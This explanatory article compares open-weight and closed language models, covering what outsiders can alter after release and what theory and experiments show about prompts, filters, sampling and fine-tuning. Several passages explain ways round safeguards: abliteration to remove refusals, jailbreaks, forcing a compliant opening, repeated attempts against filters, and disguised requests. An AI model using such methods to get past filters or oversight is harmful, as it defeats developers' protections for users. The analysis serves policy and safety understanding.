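# Open-weight and closed AI models: what outsiders can change after release

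## Which parts of an AI model can be changed, and by whom

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Models differ mostly in their weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that are set during training and determine how a model turns input into output. Some developers publish these weights. In November 2026, the Beijing laboratory Moonshot AI posted the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the download site Hugging Face, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Other developers, including Anthropic with its Claude models and OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra, keep the weights private and run the models on servers they control, where everyone else sends requests and receives answers.

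A developer's choice to publish or withhold a model's weights, the numbers that the model computes with, determines much of what outsiders can do with the model after its release. An outsider is anyone other than the developer, including a business that builds on the model, a person who chats with it, a researcher, an auditor, or a government. Anyone who can send the model a request can change its input text, but changing the weights requires either a copy of them or the developer's help.

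### The path of a request

A pharmacy might offer its customers a chat assistant that runs on a model whose weights stay with the developer. When a customer asks about a painkiller, somebody can intervene at eight points between the question and the answer.

The request reaches the developer's server with a key that identifies the pharmacy. At this account check, the developer can require proof of identity, look for patterns of misuse and block customers who break its terms. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists these controls among those a developer generally gives up by publishing the weights. Changing the account check affects who can get an answer from the model, but not what the answer is.

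The next part is the input filter, a separate program that can block a message, flag it or send it elsewhere. It is usually a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into categories. Anthropic's safety system for Claude Fable 5, for example, can route a flagged message to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions on average. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) saw it in about 8% of tasks in its own tests, mostly on scientific questions. An outsider testing Claude Fable 5 is therefore sometimes measuring Claude Opus 4.8, even though nobody has changed either model's weights.

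The system prompt, which comes before the customer's question, contains standing instructions from whoever runs the service. The pharmacy might write: "Discuss only products we stock, and send questions about dosage to a pharmacist." The operator can rewrite it in a minute, and the change affects every later conversation. But it is an instruction in ordinary language, and the model follows it only as reliably as it was trained to.

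The user's message comes next. The software joins it to the system prompt in one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with markers that show the source of each part. Both parts go through the same calculation, so text in the message can counteract the instructions in the system prompt. A jailbreak is a message that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Casper and colleagues note that both open and closed models can be vulnerable to jailbreaks.

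The calculation itself runs through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own weights and passes on a new set of numbers, the model's internal signals or activations. There are three quite different ways to intervene here:

- Fine-tuning trains the finished model further on new examples or rewards. This changes the weights, or in cheaper versions adds a small set of extra ones.
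- A direct edit changes the weights by arithmetic, with no training run. The best-known kind, abliteration, aims to remove the part of the calculation that leads to refusals.
- Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the signals while the model runs, for instance by adding a fixed list of numbers at one layer.

The model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. A short piece of software uses those scores to pick the next token and adds it to the sequence, then the calculation runs again. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is usually exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j, where T is a setting called the temperature. At a low T, the software picks the highest-scoring token nearly every time, and at a high T it picks others more often, but no value of T changes the order of the candidates. Someone with full control of this step can also,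 for example, ban certain words or force the reply to begin with "Certainly, here is", after which the model continues from that opening.

Some replies require a tool, such as a web search, a calculator or the pharmacy's stock list. The model produces a request in a set format, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text. Tools can change performance considerably without any change to the weights. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 51.1 without tools and 70.0 with them. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, it scored 72.8 without tools and 92.7 with them. These figures come from a benchmark table in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese technology news report. Removing a tool is also one of the few firm limits on what an assistant can do, because an assistant with no means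 of sending e-mail can't send any, whatever the prompt.

Last, an output filter checks the reply and can block or replace it. A company hosting the model can also add a watermark or label at this stage to show that a machine wrote the text. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that anyone running a downloaded model can leave this labelling out.

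If x is all the text in front of the model, θ is the model's weights, and p(y | x, θ) is the probability of an answer y, then prompts and tool results change x, while fine-tuning and direct edits change θ. Activation steering changes an intermediate quantity in the calculation but not x or θ. Temperature changes how the software draws y from the scores. A filter acts on x before the model runs or on y afterwards. It doesn't change the model's own tendencies, so they all remain if the filter is removed.

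### Open-weight, closed and fully open models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so others can use the model only through an app or an API, an interface through which one company's software sends requests to another's. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, also counts a model as closed if nobody outside the developer can use it. According to CSET, the developer of a closed model "prohibits, mediates, or oversees" any fine-tuning.

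A model can move from closed to open. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October 2026 and published the weights twelve days later, on 4 November. The developer cannot undo such a release, because it cannot recall the copies that others have made.

Most downloadable models are not open source, although people often call them that. One reason is that their developers release the weights but not the process that produced them. Tse and colleagues prefer "open-weight" for most public frontier models because the releases leave out the training data and training software. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024 that requires this software and enough detail about the data for others to build something similar. Fully open models, which also come with their data and code, are rare among large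 language models. One example is Apertus, which a Swiss consortium released in September 2025.

The other reason is the licence. Open-source software has to meet ten criteria, and CSET argues that a model whose licence departs from them, such as Meta's Llama 2, should not be called open source. A newer example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose licence lets people use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model but, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, sets conditions for large firms. A company that sells the model to others as a service and bills more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. A product with over 100 million monthly users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name.

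For someone who wants to change a model's behaviour, the missing training data matters more than what the model is called. Anyone with the weights can train the model further but can't change what it was originally trained on. Moonshot used this limit when it removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training material to reduce malicious use. It says the released model solves 81% of the problems on one hard cybersecurity test, against 90.5% for a version without the restriction. The reduction is modest, and the figures are the company's own. Unlike a filter, however, the restriction is part of every copy of the model, and anyone who wants to restore the lost skill has to train it back in.

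### Who can change what

The table sets out the usual position at each point. Contracts differ, and a developer can always grant more than this.

| Point of change | Developer of a closed model | Business customer of a closed model | User of a closed model | Auditor of a closed model | Anyone holding open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data | Yes, by training again | No | No | No | No |
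| Account check | Yes | Only for its own users | No | No | No check to pass |
| Input filter | Yes | Can add one, can't remove the developer's | No | Only if the developer switches it off | Can add, replace or remove |
| System prompt | Yes | Writes its own | At most, personal preferences | Writes its own through the API | Yes |
| User message | Can add text around it | Can add text around it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
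| Weights, by fine-tuning | Yes | **Middle case: hosted fine-tuning, where the developer sells it** | No | Same as a business customer | Yes |
| Weights, by direct edit | Yes | No | No | Only by special agreement | Yes |
| Activations, by steering | Yes | Normally no | No | Only by special agreement | Yes |
| Choice of words | Yes | Only the settings on offer | Rarely | Only the settings on offer | Yes |
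| Tools | Yes | Can attach its own | Can switch some on or off | Can attach its own | Yes |
| Output filter | Yes | Can add one, can't remove the developer's | No | Only if the developer switches it off | Can add, replace or remove |

Hosted fine-tuning falls between open-weight and closed access. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains the model on its own servers, and the customer can use the result but doesn't receive the weights. The training changes the weights, but the developer chooses the method, can inspect the examples and can keep its filters on the new version.

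Without a special agreement, an outside auditor of a closed model has roughly the same access as a paying customer, and CSET describes the scope for scrutiny as often highly constrained. Tse and colleagues observe that some research into how models work internally requires the weights and activations, which an API alone does not provide.

The last column applies only to people who run the model themselves. Someone who chats with Kimi K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's website is in the same position as the user of a closed model, because Moonshot runs the servers and sets the filters and system prompt. Running the largest models is also hard. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill about 5.6 terabytes at the usual two bytes each. Even compressed to four bits per weight, they take up 1.4 terabytes, according to IT之家, far more than a single consumer graphics card can hold. Tse and colleagues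 conclude that misuse of the very largest open-weight models is mostly a matter for well-resourced actors, but that holds only for a while. *Open-weight models*, a running list of results from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer card match frontier performance within a year or less.

The table also shows that "without retraining" covers different changes for open-weight and closed models. Fine-tuning is the only change to a finished model that requires training. Prompts, tools, sampling settings and filters require neither training nor the weights, so a business customer of a closed model can use all of them to some extent. Activation steering and direct weight edits don't require training either, but they normally require the weights, because they change the model's internal calculations or the weight file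 itself. (A developer could offer steering as a paid service, as some do with fine-tuning.) Without retraining, someone with open weights can therefore also steer and edit the model, while almost everyone outside the developer of a closed model can change only prompts, tools and a few settings, and add filters. If an experiment uses steering to produce a large change in an open-weight model without retraining, a business that rents a closed model can't repeat it.

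### The ceiling on a change

Here, the ceiling of a kind of access means the largest change it can produce in a stated behaviour of a model. Let B be a measurable behaviour, such as the share of a fixed list of requests that the model refuses. Let B₀ be its value before anyone intervenes, and let A be the set of all interventions that the access allows. The ceiling is the largest value of |B(a) − B₀| over all a in A, where B(a) is the value of B after intervention a.

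Part of the comparison between open and closed models follows from this definition alone. Anyone who holds a model's weights can write any prompt and add any filter that a customer could, and can also steer and edit the model. The ceiling for a given model is therefore at least as high with the weights as without them. Experiments are needed to show whether it is higher, and by how much. This argument doesn't extend to comparisons between two different models, since a prompt might change one of them more than fine-tuning changes the other.

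Knowing how far a behaviour can be changed is useful only if we also know how the change affects the model's other abilities. For example, a pharmacy can raise its assistant's refusal rate to 100% by installing an output filter that blocks every reply, but the assistant then can't answer any questions. Good comparisons therefore measure how far a behaviour can be changed while the model stays about as good at everything else.

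No experiment can measure the ceiling directly. Suppose a model refuses 90% of a list of requests, and a researcher tries 200 system prompts, the best of which lowers the refusal rate to 60%. The ceiling for prompts is then at least 30 percentage points, but it could be as high as 90, because an untried prompt might work better. The researcher can't try them all, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences of just 100 tokens.

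Failed attempts to find a prompt that works are some evidence that none exists, and the strength of that evidence depends on how the search was done. Two hundred failures from an automated search that builds on its own near misses are better evidence than two hundred failed guesses by hand. But even a long search shows only that nobody has found such a prompt yet. Showing that none exists requires a proof that covers the whole set of prompts.

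One successful attempt to change a model is enough to show that outsiders can change it. For an open-weight model, this result remains valid because the released file does not change. The developer of a closed model can alter its filters or weights the following week, and the result then describes only an earlier version of the service.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The models that outsiders can fully alter are months behind the closed frontier, and much of this would matter less if they were years behind. In the latest measurement, the best open-weight model trailed by about three months, and most other estimates from 2026 fall between four and eight months.

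The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses a combined benchmark score from Artificial Analysis that allows comparison over time. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

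The lag depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. For earlier releases, Raschka finds lags of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. There is no clear trend in these figures.

Epoch AI avoids the problem by averaging over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and gets four months on its own index. Its rule is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older closed model unless the closed one is significantly better. If Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average would be six months. Raschka's rule is closer to the strict version, so it is fairer to compare his three months with Epoch's six. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the dates, models and tests in each index.

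A US government agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a longer lag. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the US frontier on an overall measure, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Cybersecurity has received the closest attention. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) placed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, four to seven months behind the most capable closed models, compared with the six to ten months it had measured for earlier open-weight models. In October, Epoch put the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Kimi K3 also fell well short of the newest closed models in preliminary cyber tests (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

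The gap also varies widely by task, even for the same model. In the results IT之家 published, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 65.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, compared with 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. On Program Bench, Kimi scores 31.5 and Claude scores 65.0.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, because Chinese laboratories have lost access to rented chips and American laboratories have made it harder to train a new model on their models' outputs. The forecast has little method behind it. The article also treats Epoch's six to seven months as a general gap, but Epoch measured it only on cyber tasks.

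There are better reasons to think that published estimates understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. Epoch and Raschka can also compare only publicly available models, and the leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their strongest models.

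## What mathematics says about prompts and filters

Researchers have tried to prove an upper limit on what prompts can do to a language model by studying attention, the step that carries information from one word to another. The limit they found holds only within a single layer. For filters, the mathematics is simpler and the limits are firmer.

### Attention in a single layer

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In the sentence "The tablets in the drawer are soft because they melted", the vector for "they" is of little use until attention combines it with the vector for "tablets". Each layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head computes a weighted average over that token and the ones before it.

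Let xᵢ be the vector for token i. The head gives each pair of tokens a score, sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀHxⱼ, where H is a grid of numbers that comes from the model's weights. (A scaling constant is left out here.) It then turns the scores into shares that are positive and add up to 1:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ)

Engineers usually call these shares attention weights, but they are not part of the model's weights, because the model computes them separately for each text. The head's output for token i is tᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ = W_V xⱼ is the information passed on from token j, and W_V is another grid from the weights. Suppose the shares for "they" are 0.6 for "tablets" and 0.4 for "drawer", and the information passed on from those two words is the single numbers 10 and 20. The output for "they" is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14.

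Now put something in front of the text. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what such a prefix can do to the attention among the words that follow it. Take a prefix of one token with vector s, and let αᵢ be the share of attention that token i gives to it. The prefix adds one term to the sum at the bottom of the fraction and leaves the top alone. Every other share therefore shrinks by the same factor:

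A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − αᵢ)Aᵢⱼ

If two tokens have attention shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and a prefix takes half the attention, their shares fall to 0.3 and 0.2, but their ratio stays at 1.5. No choice of prefix changes this ratio, because both shares are multiplied by the same factor, 1 − αᵢ, where αᵢ is the share the prefix takes.

Fine-tuning has no such restriction, because it can change H and so raise one score relative to another. The ratio of two shares is the exponential of the difference between their scores. To change a ratio of 1.5 to its reciprocal, 0.67, fine-tuning only has to change that difference by about 0.81.

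The head's output changes in an equally simple way:

t′ᵢ = αᵢW_V s + (1 − αᵢ)tᵢ

The old output shrinks, and the prefix adds a multiple of W_V s, which is the same vector whatever the user has written. The user's text affects only αᵢ, which sets the size of that addition. If the prefix passes on the number 30 and takes half the attention, the output of 14 becomes 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 14 = 22. A longer prefix adds a mixture of several fixed vectors, so it can shift the output in more directions, but in the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the mixture stayed nearly constant from one input to the next.

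The derivation covers ordinary text prompts and two stronger methods that use trained vectors. A soft prompt places these vectors, which need not correspond to any word, in front of the input. Prefix-tuning does the same at every layer. Both methods leave the model's weights unchanged but require access to its internals, so a customer of a closed model can normally use only text prompts.

Petrov and colleagues tested the consequences on very small models. They trained a model with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time by attending to the smallest digits first. Descending order requires the opposite attention pattern. Full fine-tuning taught the model to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning scored 0%.

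Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. Another small model had learned four tasks in equal proportion: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. When nothing indicated which task to do, it did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix could select any one of them with at least 90% accuracy. In a model with 40 layers, a prefix could even combine two learned skills, sorting the digits and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But it scored only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred. In a smaller model, a form of fine-tuning learned the counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trainable values scored 0%.

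From this, Petrov and colleagues concluded that a prompt can bring out or combine the skills a model has but can't teach it a wholly new one. They also concluded that if a jailbreak can produce harmful behaviour, the model already had the skill behind it, and the developer's safety training had hidden that skill without removing it. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from sorting digits, and they left open how far it applies to large models. A frontier model has learned so many skills that being limited to them may not restrict what a prompt can do by much.

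### What happens in the next layer

The ratios stay the same within one layer for a given set of inputs to that layer. But a prefix changes the layer's outputs, which become the inputs to the next layer, where the ratios can change.

For example, suppose each token's signal is a single number, and the second layer scores a pair of tokens by multiplying their numbers. The current token has the signal 1, and two earlier tokens have 1 and 0.6. The scores are then 1 and 0.6, so the first token gets about 1.5 times as much attention as the second. Now suppose a prefix in the first layer passes on −3 and takes half of every token's attention. The current token's signal becomes 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 1 = −1, and the two earlier signals become −1 and −1.2. The new scores are 1 and 1.2, so the first token now gets about 0.8 times as much attention as the second. The prefix has reversed the order of the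 two tokens, although it changed no ratio in the first layer.

In general, let μ be the vector that the prefix adds, and let every token give it the same share α. The second layer's score for tokens i and j is then

α²μᵀHμ + α(1 − α)(tᵢᵀHμ + μᵀHtⱼ) + (1 − α)²tᵢᵀHtⱼ

The term μᵀHtⱼ differs from one earlier token to another, so it can shift attention between them. The prefix still can't change H itself, which determines how the contents of two tokens combine into a score. Petrov and colleagues argue that fine-tuning therefore remains more powerful even in deeper models. But that is an argument about how efficiently a prefix can work, and they gave no general proof that some behaviour of a deep model lies beyond every prefix. (They did describe one such model, in which a layer multiplies everything by zero. Nothing put in front of the text can affect its answers, but ordinary training would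 hardly produce it.)

Petrov, Torr and Bibi changed their wording accordingly. The 2023 version of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* called soft prompts and prefixes "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning and said that they "cannot learn novel tasks" that need new attention patterns. The 2024 version, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, calls them "potentially less expressive" and says that they "may not be able to learn" such tasks. People who cite the paper as proof that prompting is weaker than fine-tuning are relying on a claim that the published version softened.

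### Models built to follow any prompt

Other proofs suggest the opposite. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) showed how to construct a transformer (the kind of network behind nearly all language models) that soft prompts can steer to approximate any function in a broad class. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) then proved that a single attention head can approximate any continuous function, given the right prefix.

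The same three researchers proved that a prefix can't change attention among the user's words and that a prefix can make a model compute almost anything. These results don't conflict. Petrov explains in his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), that the second result doesn't depend on changing attention over the user's text. It uses attention to approximate a smooth function directly.

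The clearest construction is a recent one. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, treat the prompt as a table of worked examples. Each vector in the prompt stores a point xᵢ and the correct answer there, yᵢ. When a query x arrives, the attention head gives each stored point a share that depends on its distance from x, and the output is the weighted average

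Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²)yᵢ / Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²)

where h sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. To find the prompt, they solve a set of linear equations that make the attention scores match these exponents. The query also attends to itself, which would spoil the average, so they raise the scores of all the prompt vectors until that contribution is negligible. The query is a single vector, so the user's text contains no ratios to preserve. All the useful ratios are between entries in the prompt, and the person who writes the prompt controls those.

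Storing answers this way can require very long prompts. For the smoothest functions that Hsu and Lai cover, the average squared error falls roughly as n^(−2/(2+d)), where n is the length of the prompt and d is the number of dimensions in which the input varies. Halving the error takes a prompt 4 times as long when d is 2, 64 times as long when d is 10, and about two quadrillion times as long when d is 100. Hsu and Lai leave open whether shorter prompts could work as well.

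Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that prompting with ordinary tokens is Turing-complete, meaning one fixed transformer can carry out any computation a computer can, given the right prompt. In their construction, the prompt is a program with instructions to move along two tapes of zeros and ones, write a symbol, jump to another instruction or halt. The transformer's weights act as an interpreter that runs the program one step at a time.

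The model has to write these steps out and consult them later, much as a person does long division on paper. A computation of t steps on an ordinary Turing machine takes at most about t log t written steps. Without written steps, a transformer of this kind can't even tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and simplified attention that goes entirely to the highest-scoring token, whereas real models round their numbers and spread their attention over many tokens.

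These theorems all concern different models from the ones people rent or download. Qiu and colleagues proved that there is a model that can compute any computable function if given the right prompt. A business that rents a closed model wants to know whether that model has a prompt for a particular task, and the proof does not answer this.

Hsu and Lai likewise criticize earlier proofs for relying on particular weights that training may never find or even approximate. Their theorem avoids this problem because it holds for almost every random choice of weights. But it covers only a network with one layer and one attention head, without the feedforward parts that process each token separately. Hsu and Lai say it is not obvious that adding the missing parts would preserve the result. The theorem also requires soft prompts, which a customer of a closed model normally can't supply.

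Even when a suitable prompt exists, it may be hard to find. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) notes that the proof for prefixes includes no method for training them and no experiments. In one of Hsu and Lai's two test networks, the prompt they had calculated worked as predicted, but training a prompt in the usual way produced nothing useful. They blame the scale of the random weights, which made the training numerically unworkable.

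One limit on prompting applies to every model. If the vocabulary has V tokens, there are Vⁿ text prompts of n tokens, so they can produce at most Vⁿ different behaviours. But there are V to the power V possible rules that assign a one-token reply to each one-token message. Producing all of them would require prompts at least V tokens long, or 100,000 tokens for a vocabulary of that size, so no model can be made to follow every possible rule with short prompts. Most of these rules are gibberish that nobody would want, so the limit has little bearing on useful behaviour.

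Counting also shows how much access to a model's internals adds. Petrov and colleagues tried each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary of LLaMA-7B, an early open-weight model from Meta, as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different completions. When they instead adjusted one soft-prompt vector, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences without searching exhaustively. Fine-tuning allows far more variation still, because the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, at two bytes each, hold about 2.7 million times as many bits as a prompt of a million tokens from a 100,000-token vocabulary.

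Mathematics therefore gives no useful ceiling for prompts on a real, trained model. How far prompts move such models is a question for experiments.

### What a filter does to the remaining answers

An output filter is easier to analyse, because it acts on finished answers. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives the answer y to some request, and let p(B) be the total probability of all the answers that the filter blocks. If the software keeps drawing answers until one passes, each allowed answer appears with probability

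q(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(B))

Removing the blocked answers divides the probability of each allowed answer by the same number, so the ratios between them stay the same. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant answers a question about painkillers carefully 50% of the time, vaguely 30% and dangerously 20%. A filter that removes every dangerous answer raises the other two to 62.5% and 37.5%, so the careful answer is still 1.67 times as common as the vague one. If the filter instead replaces each dangerous answer with a refusal, the careful and vague answers stay at 50% and 30%, and the customer sees a refusal 20% of the time.

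A filter can remove a behaviour completely if it detects every instance. It can't produce an answer that the model never gives, or make the assistant more careful when it would otherwise have been vague. A prompt can make the assistant more careful. It preserves the ratios of attention within one layer, but it can change the relative probabilities of finished answers.

The rule applies only to filters that judge whole answers. Software that bans words as the model writes can change the ratios. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin its answer in either of two ways, and that it goes on to use a banned word half the time after the first opening but never after the second. A filter on whole answers lets through twice as many answers with the second opening as with the first. Banning the word as the model writes leaves the two openings equally common, because no answers are discarded.

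An input filter doesn't change the model's output probabilities for the requests it lets through. If it sends a flagged message to another model, as with Claude Fable 5, the answer follows the other model's probabilities instead.

No filter is likely to be perfect. According to theoretical arguments drawn from cryptography, a filter that uses much less computation than the model can't catch every harmful request, because someone can disguise a request so that the model can decode it but the filter can't.

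### Drawing many answers

A person who can't change a model's probabilities can still ask it the same question many times. Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction p of answers and each draw is independent. The chance that one answer lacks the behaviour is 1 − p, and the chance that n answers all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour has a base rate of 3%, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 46% with 20 samples and 95% with 100. For a small base rate p, it takes roughly 3/p samples to reach 95%, or about three million if the base rate is one in a million. If p is exactly zero, no number of samples is enough. The samples must also be able to differ, so the method fails if the temperature is so low that the model gives the same answer every time.

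The formula implies that a safety tester who draws 100 answers and sees nothing wrong can't rule out a harmful behaviour with a base rate of 3%. A model with that rate would pass the test about one time in twenty. A service running such a model for a million users would show the behaviour thousands of times a day.

A filter lowers the chance that any one attempt produces a harmful answer, but repeated attempts can make up for this. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer 3% of the time and an output filter catches 99% of those. Each attempt then has a 0.03% chance of success, so the chance of at least one success is about 3% in 100 attempts and 95% in 10,000. This assumes that the filter's misses are random. If it always catches a particular kind of answer, repeating the same request won't get one past it.

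### Choosing the best of n answers

A person who can score a model's answers can also draw n of them and keep the best. This method, called best-of-n sampling, needs no access to the weights. Unlike a plain filter, it changes the ratios between answers. If a model gives two answers equally often and the first scores higher, keeping the better of two draws yields the first answer 75% of the time, because the second is kept only when both draws produce it.

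The usual measure of how far a method has moved a model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over the new distribution q. It is zero when nothing has changed. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that, for any request, best-of-n sampling moves a model by at most

log(n) − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. In the example with two answers, the bound is 0.19 and the actual divergence is 0.13. The bound grows slowly: each tenfold increase in the number of samples adds only about 2.3 once n is large. The table compares it with the chance that a behaviour turns up at all, which is also the highest rate that best-of-n sampling can give it.

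| Samples drawn | Base rate 3% | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 0.001% | Upper bound on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0 |
| 20 | 46% | 2.0% | 0.02% | 2.05 |
| 100 | 95% | 9.5% | 0.1% | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 1.0% | 5.91 |

Best-of-n sampling can make an answer at most n times as likely as before. The sampler can choose an answer only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the answer's original probability. The method can make a fairly common behaviour dominant, but a rare one stays rare unless n is enormous. Fine-tuning has no such cap and can in principle make a one-in-a-million answer the usual one.

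The software can also choose in stages, drawing n versions of the next few words, keeping the best and continuing from there. According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, this generally reaches a similar balance between score and divergence with about a tenth as many samples. Each stage can make the words it selects up to n times as likely, so k stages can make an answer up to nᵏ times as likely.

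A customer of a closed model pays for every answer, and the developer can notice thousands of near-identical requests. Someone running a downloaded copy pays only for the computing, and nobody else can see how many answers they have generated.

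## Experiments comparing prompts, steering and training

Researchers have compared how prompts, steering and training affect a model's skill, such as how often it answers correctly, and its habits, such as whether it asks the user questions before starting work. On skill, a good prompt can match or beat a modest amount of training. Results on habits vary far more, with a short instruction changing some almost completely and others hardly at all.

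### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

People usually improve a prompt by reading the model's mistakes and adding instructions to prevent them. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) automated this with a program of the same name that rewrites prompts without changing the model's weights.

One of the systems they improved answers questions that need facts from several documents. It runs a search, summarises what it finds, and then calls a language model to write a second search query. The prompt for that last step began as a single line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA works on such a prompt as follows:

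1. It splits the example problems into a practice set and a selection set, and scores the starting prompt on every problem in the selection set.
2. It picks a prompt from its pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
3. It runs the system with that prompt on a few practice problems. It records the model's reasoning, the tool calls, the score and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message.
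4. It gives this record and the current prompt to a language model, with a request to work out what went right or wrong and write a better prompt.
5. It runs the new prompt on the same few problems. If the average score rises, it scores the prompt on the whole selection set and adds it to the pool. If not, it drops the prompt.
6. It goes back to step 2 until it has used up its allowance of trial runs, then returns the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

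The choice in step 2 makes a large difference. Suppose prompt A solves problems 1, 2 and 3 and prompt B solves only problem 4. A program that always builds on the prompt with the best average score would never return to B, even though B can solve a problem that A can't. GEPA keeps every prompt that has the top score on at least one problem, unless another prompt does at least as well on every problem and better on some. It then picks one with probability proportional to the number of problems on which it has the top score, which here means A 75% of the time and B 25%. On four tasks, this rule produced an average gain of 12.4 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for always building on the prompt with the best average.

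The prompt was expanded from one line to about a page, telling the model to look for documents that the first search had missed and giving examples. For example, if the first summary contains the population of a small parish but the question asks about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

### Prompt search against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards. GRPO has the model answer the same problem several times, compares each answer's score with the group's average, and adjusts the weights to make the above-average answers more likely. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. For each task, GRPO had 24,000 trial runs, each a scored attempt at one problem.

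| Task | Untouched model | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's trial runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
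| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA won on five of the six tasks, with an average lead of about 6 points. Most of that lead came from the two tasks that involve finding documents. On the other four, its average lead was less than one point, and on one of them, AIME, it trailed by 6 points.

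The paper's best-known figure, "up to 35x fewer rollouts" (trial runs), comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. But GEPA improved the IFBench score by 1.7 points while GRPO slightly lowered it, so the ratio doesn't compare how many rollouts each method needed for a similar gain. Across all six tasks, GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO, most of them to choose between prompts it had already written.

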